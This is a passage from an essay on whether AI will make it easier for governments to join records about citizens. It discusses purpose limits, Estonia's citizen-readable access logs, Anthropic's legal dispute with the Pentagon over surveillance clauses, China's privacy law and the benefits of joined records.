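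In all three cases, instructions from the top got the records moving quickly, and at least two needed only conventional software. The serious obstacle was the law, which stopped one transfer, restricted another and has so far allowed the third. But these were simple records, such as addresses and citizenship flags. Searching millions of doctors' notes or case files would depend much more on language models.

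### Purpose limits

The German census judgment and the American privacy statutes both rely on purpose limits, which restrict what an agency may use records for. Someone outside the agency has to enforce these limits, and can do so only after learning of a breach. The IRS shared tens of thousands of addresses with ICE before a judge stopped it. A court can order ICE to delete an address, but officers may already have visited the house.

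AI agents could shorten the time available for a legal challenge. If an agency can search and combine a million files overnight, a lawsuit filed the next morning can only limit how the agency uses the results. Purpose limits would therefore work better if they were built into the system that releases the records than if they were enforced through lawsuits. Estonia's exchange system, for instance, checks whether an agency has permission before releasing an answer. But the government that runs such a system can change the permissions, so a court or parliament would still have to supervise it.

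AI also makes the purpose of a search harder to define. An official who asks an agent to "look for anything unusual" about a person hasn't named a purpose, and the agent may read dozens of fields to answer. But the official's instruction is written down, which gives an auditor better evidence than a phone call between two bureaus would.

### Logs that citizens can read

Estonians can check on a government website which agencies have looked at their records in participating databases. This is a good defence against nosy officials. A police officer who looks up a former girlfriend knows that she may find the entry and complain, so even a small risk of being caught can make him hesitate.

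The defence is weaker when the government itself wants the search. The log doesn't cover every Estonian database, and the police can keep searches secret during an investigation. A citizen who sees an entry also needs an independent regulator or court to complain to. AI could also make the log less informative. If a ministry's AI agent scanned every resident's file each night, everyone would see the same entry, and nobody could tell whom the ministry was interested in.

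An authoritarian ruler might also want detailed logs, to see which security officials had been reading files on his allies. He would be much less likely to let citizens read the logs, since dissidents could find out that the police were watching them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies that make AI models can also refuse to let governments use them for surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

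Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the chronology from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered it to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

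Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, but it may not punish Anthropic by telling contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

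On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk that legally allows the government to blacklist it.

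Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

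A company's refusal to allow "any lawful use" of its AI might matter because its contract could forbid surveillance that the law allows. American agencies can buy some location and browsing data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and combining those data with government records could be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance. But the clause in Anthropic's contract protected only Americans, and it applied to a department that doesn't run the tax, Social Security or Medicaid systems.

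### Could a government use another model?

A refusal works only if the government can't easily get a substitute. Even the ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to buy from a competitor. The government could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its developer can forbid surveillance in the licence, but can't monitor a ministry's copy or switch it off.

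A leading AI company probably also couldn't stop a government from joining records by withholding its model, because the task doesn't require the best model available. Models much weaker than today's already matched database fields well, and in the tests on people's records, conventional software often linked them about as accurately as language models did. Without the leading company's model, the government might get more errors or have to pay more people to check the results.

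A refusal may also delay a project while staff replace the model, and it can start a public argument about a programme that officials would have preferred to keep quiet. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon started a public argument, though it was about what the contract would permit rather than a particular surveillance programme. Anthropic could publicly refuse its government, sue it and win in one court. A Chinese company would find it much harder to do the same, and the police in China can turn to domestic developers that have little power to resist.

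### Does China's privacy law restrain the state?

China has its own privacy laws, some of which resemble the European Union's. In *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), Jia notes that only about half of the more than 130 countries with data privacy laws are free. He asks why a government that runs a huge surveillance system would also protect privacy.

Jia argues that the laws help the party keep its surveillance system. A black market in personal data has thrived in China, and anger about privacy scandals has grown. By punishing data thieves and fining technology companies, the central government can present itself as the public's protector, which may make people less critical of its own intrusions. Jia accepts that China also wants to build trust in its digital economy, gain influence abroad and protect national security, but he thinks these aims explain only part of what it has done.

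Chinese courts and officials treat the country's privacy laws as real law, much like contract law, and sometimes apply them to parts of the state. A national legislative office declared that local rules allowing traffic police to search drivers' phones were unlawful. Prosecutors and others have brought tightly controlled public-interest lawsuits against state bodies. But the laws also contain exemptions for state surveillance that no court can review. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, for example, applies to government agencies but doesn't require them to tell people that their data is being used if doing so would impede the agencies' official duties.

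The official account blames privacy intrusions on criminals, greedy companies and careless local governments, but never on the central party-state. Beijing likewise blamed local officials when it condemned the misuse of red health codes in Henan. Chinese privacy law may therefore restrain a city's police without restraining the ministry above them. This would suit a ruler who wanted only the centre to have full access, because the law could stop agencies from reading one another's files while exempting the centre.

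Privacy law could also hinder the centre by giving officials a better excuse for refusing to share records, whatever their real reason. But the city office that cited privacy to withhold its marriage records used that excuse only with its neighbours, not with its superiors.

### The case for joining records

Keeping records apart also harms people. By early 2000, the CIA knew that a man with links to al-Qaeda had an American visa, but it did not put him on a watch list until August 2001, a few weeks before he helped hijack a plane. Fragmentation costs money too. Congress's audit office estimated in 2024 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Joined records would prevent only some of that, but supporters of the 2025 order could point to a real problem. Nextgov's *Ending data silos* (2025) describes silos as a long-standing obstacle to transparency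 and accountability.

*Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, argues that the order helps with deportations while weakening privacy, and isn't really about efficiency. The three disputed transfers partly support this, since the government used the records for immigration enforcement and voter checks, not to recover overpayments. But the order could have a bad effect in some agencies and still reduce fraud in others.

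Joining records for a narrow purpose can work well. In 2020, Congress passed a law giving the Treasury temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths to stop payments to dead people. The Treasury said in January 2025 that it had prevented or recovered $31 million in the first five months of access. Congress chose the records, the purpose and the time limit, and anyone wrongly listed as dead has a strong reason to complain.

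Citizens can also gain directly. A family that qualifies for a benefit may never claim it because the form requires papers from four offices. An agency with access to those records could pay the family without waiting for a claim. Clearer records also make it easier to correct a mistake once instead of at every office. AI could bring these advantages to governments that can't afford a new database.

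The "narrow corridor" that Bullock and colleagues describe also implies that a free society needs a capable state. A democracy that can't find tax cheats or pay benefits on time may lose voters to somebody who promises to remove the obstacles. Denmark has had a central population register with personal numbers since 1968 and remains one of the world's freest countries. This suggests that joined records are compatible with freedom as long as courts, journalists and voters can punish their misuse.

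The Netherlands also had courts, a free press and elections when it built its register in the 1930s. After Germany occupied the country, the Dutch had no lawful way to dismantle the register. In March 1943 a resistance group blew up the Amsterdam registry to keep its records from the Germans, destroying about 15 per cent of the cards.
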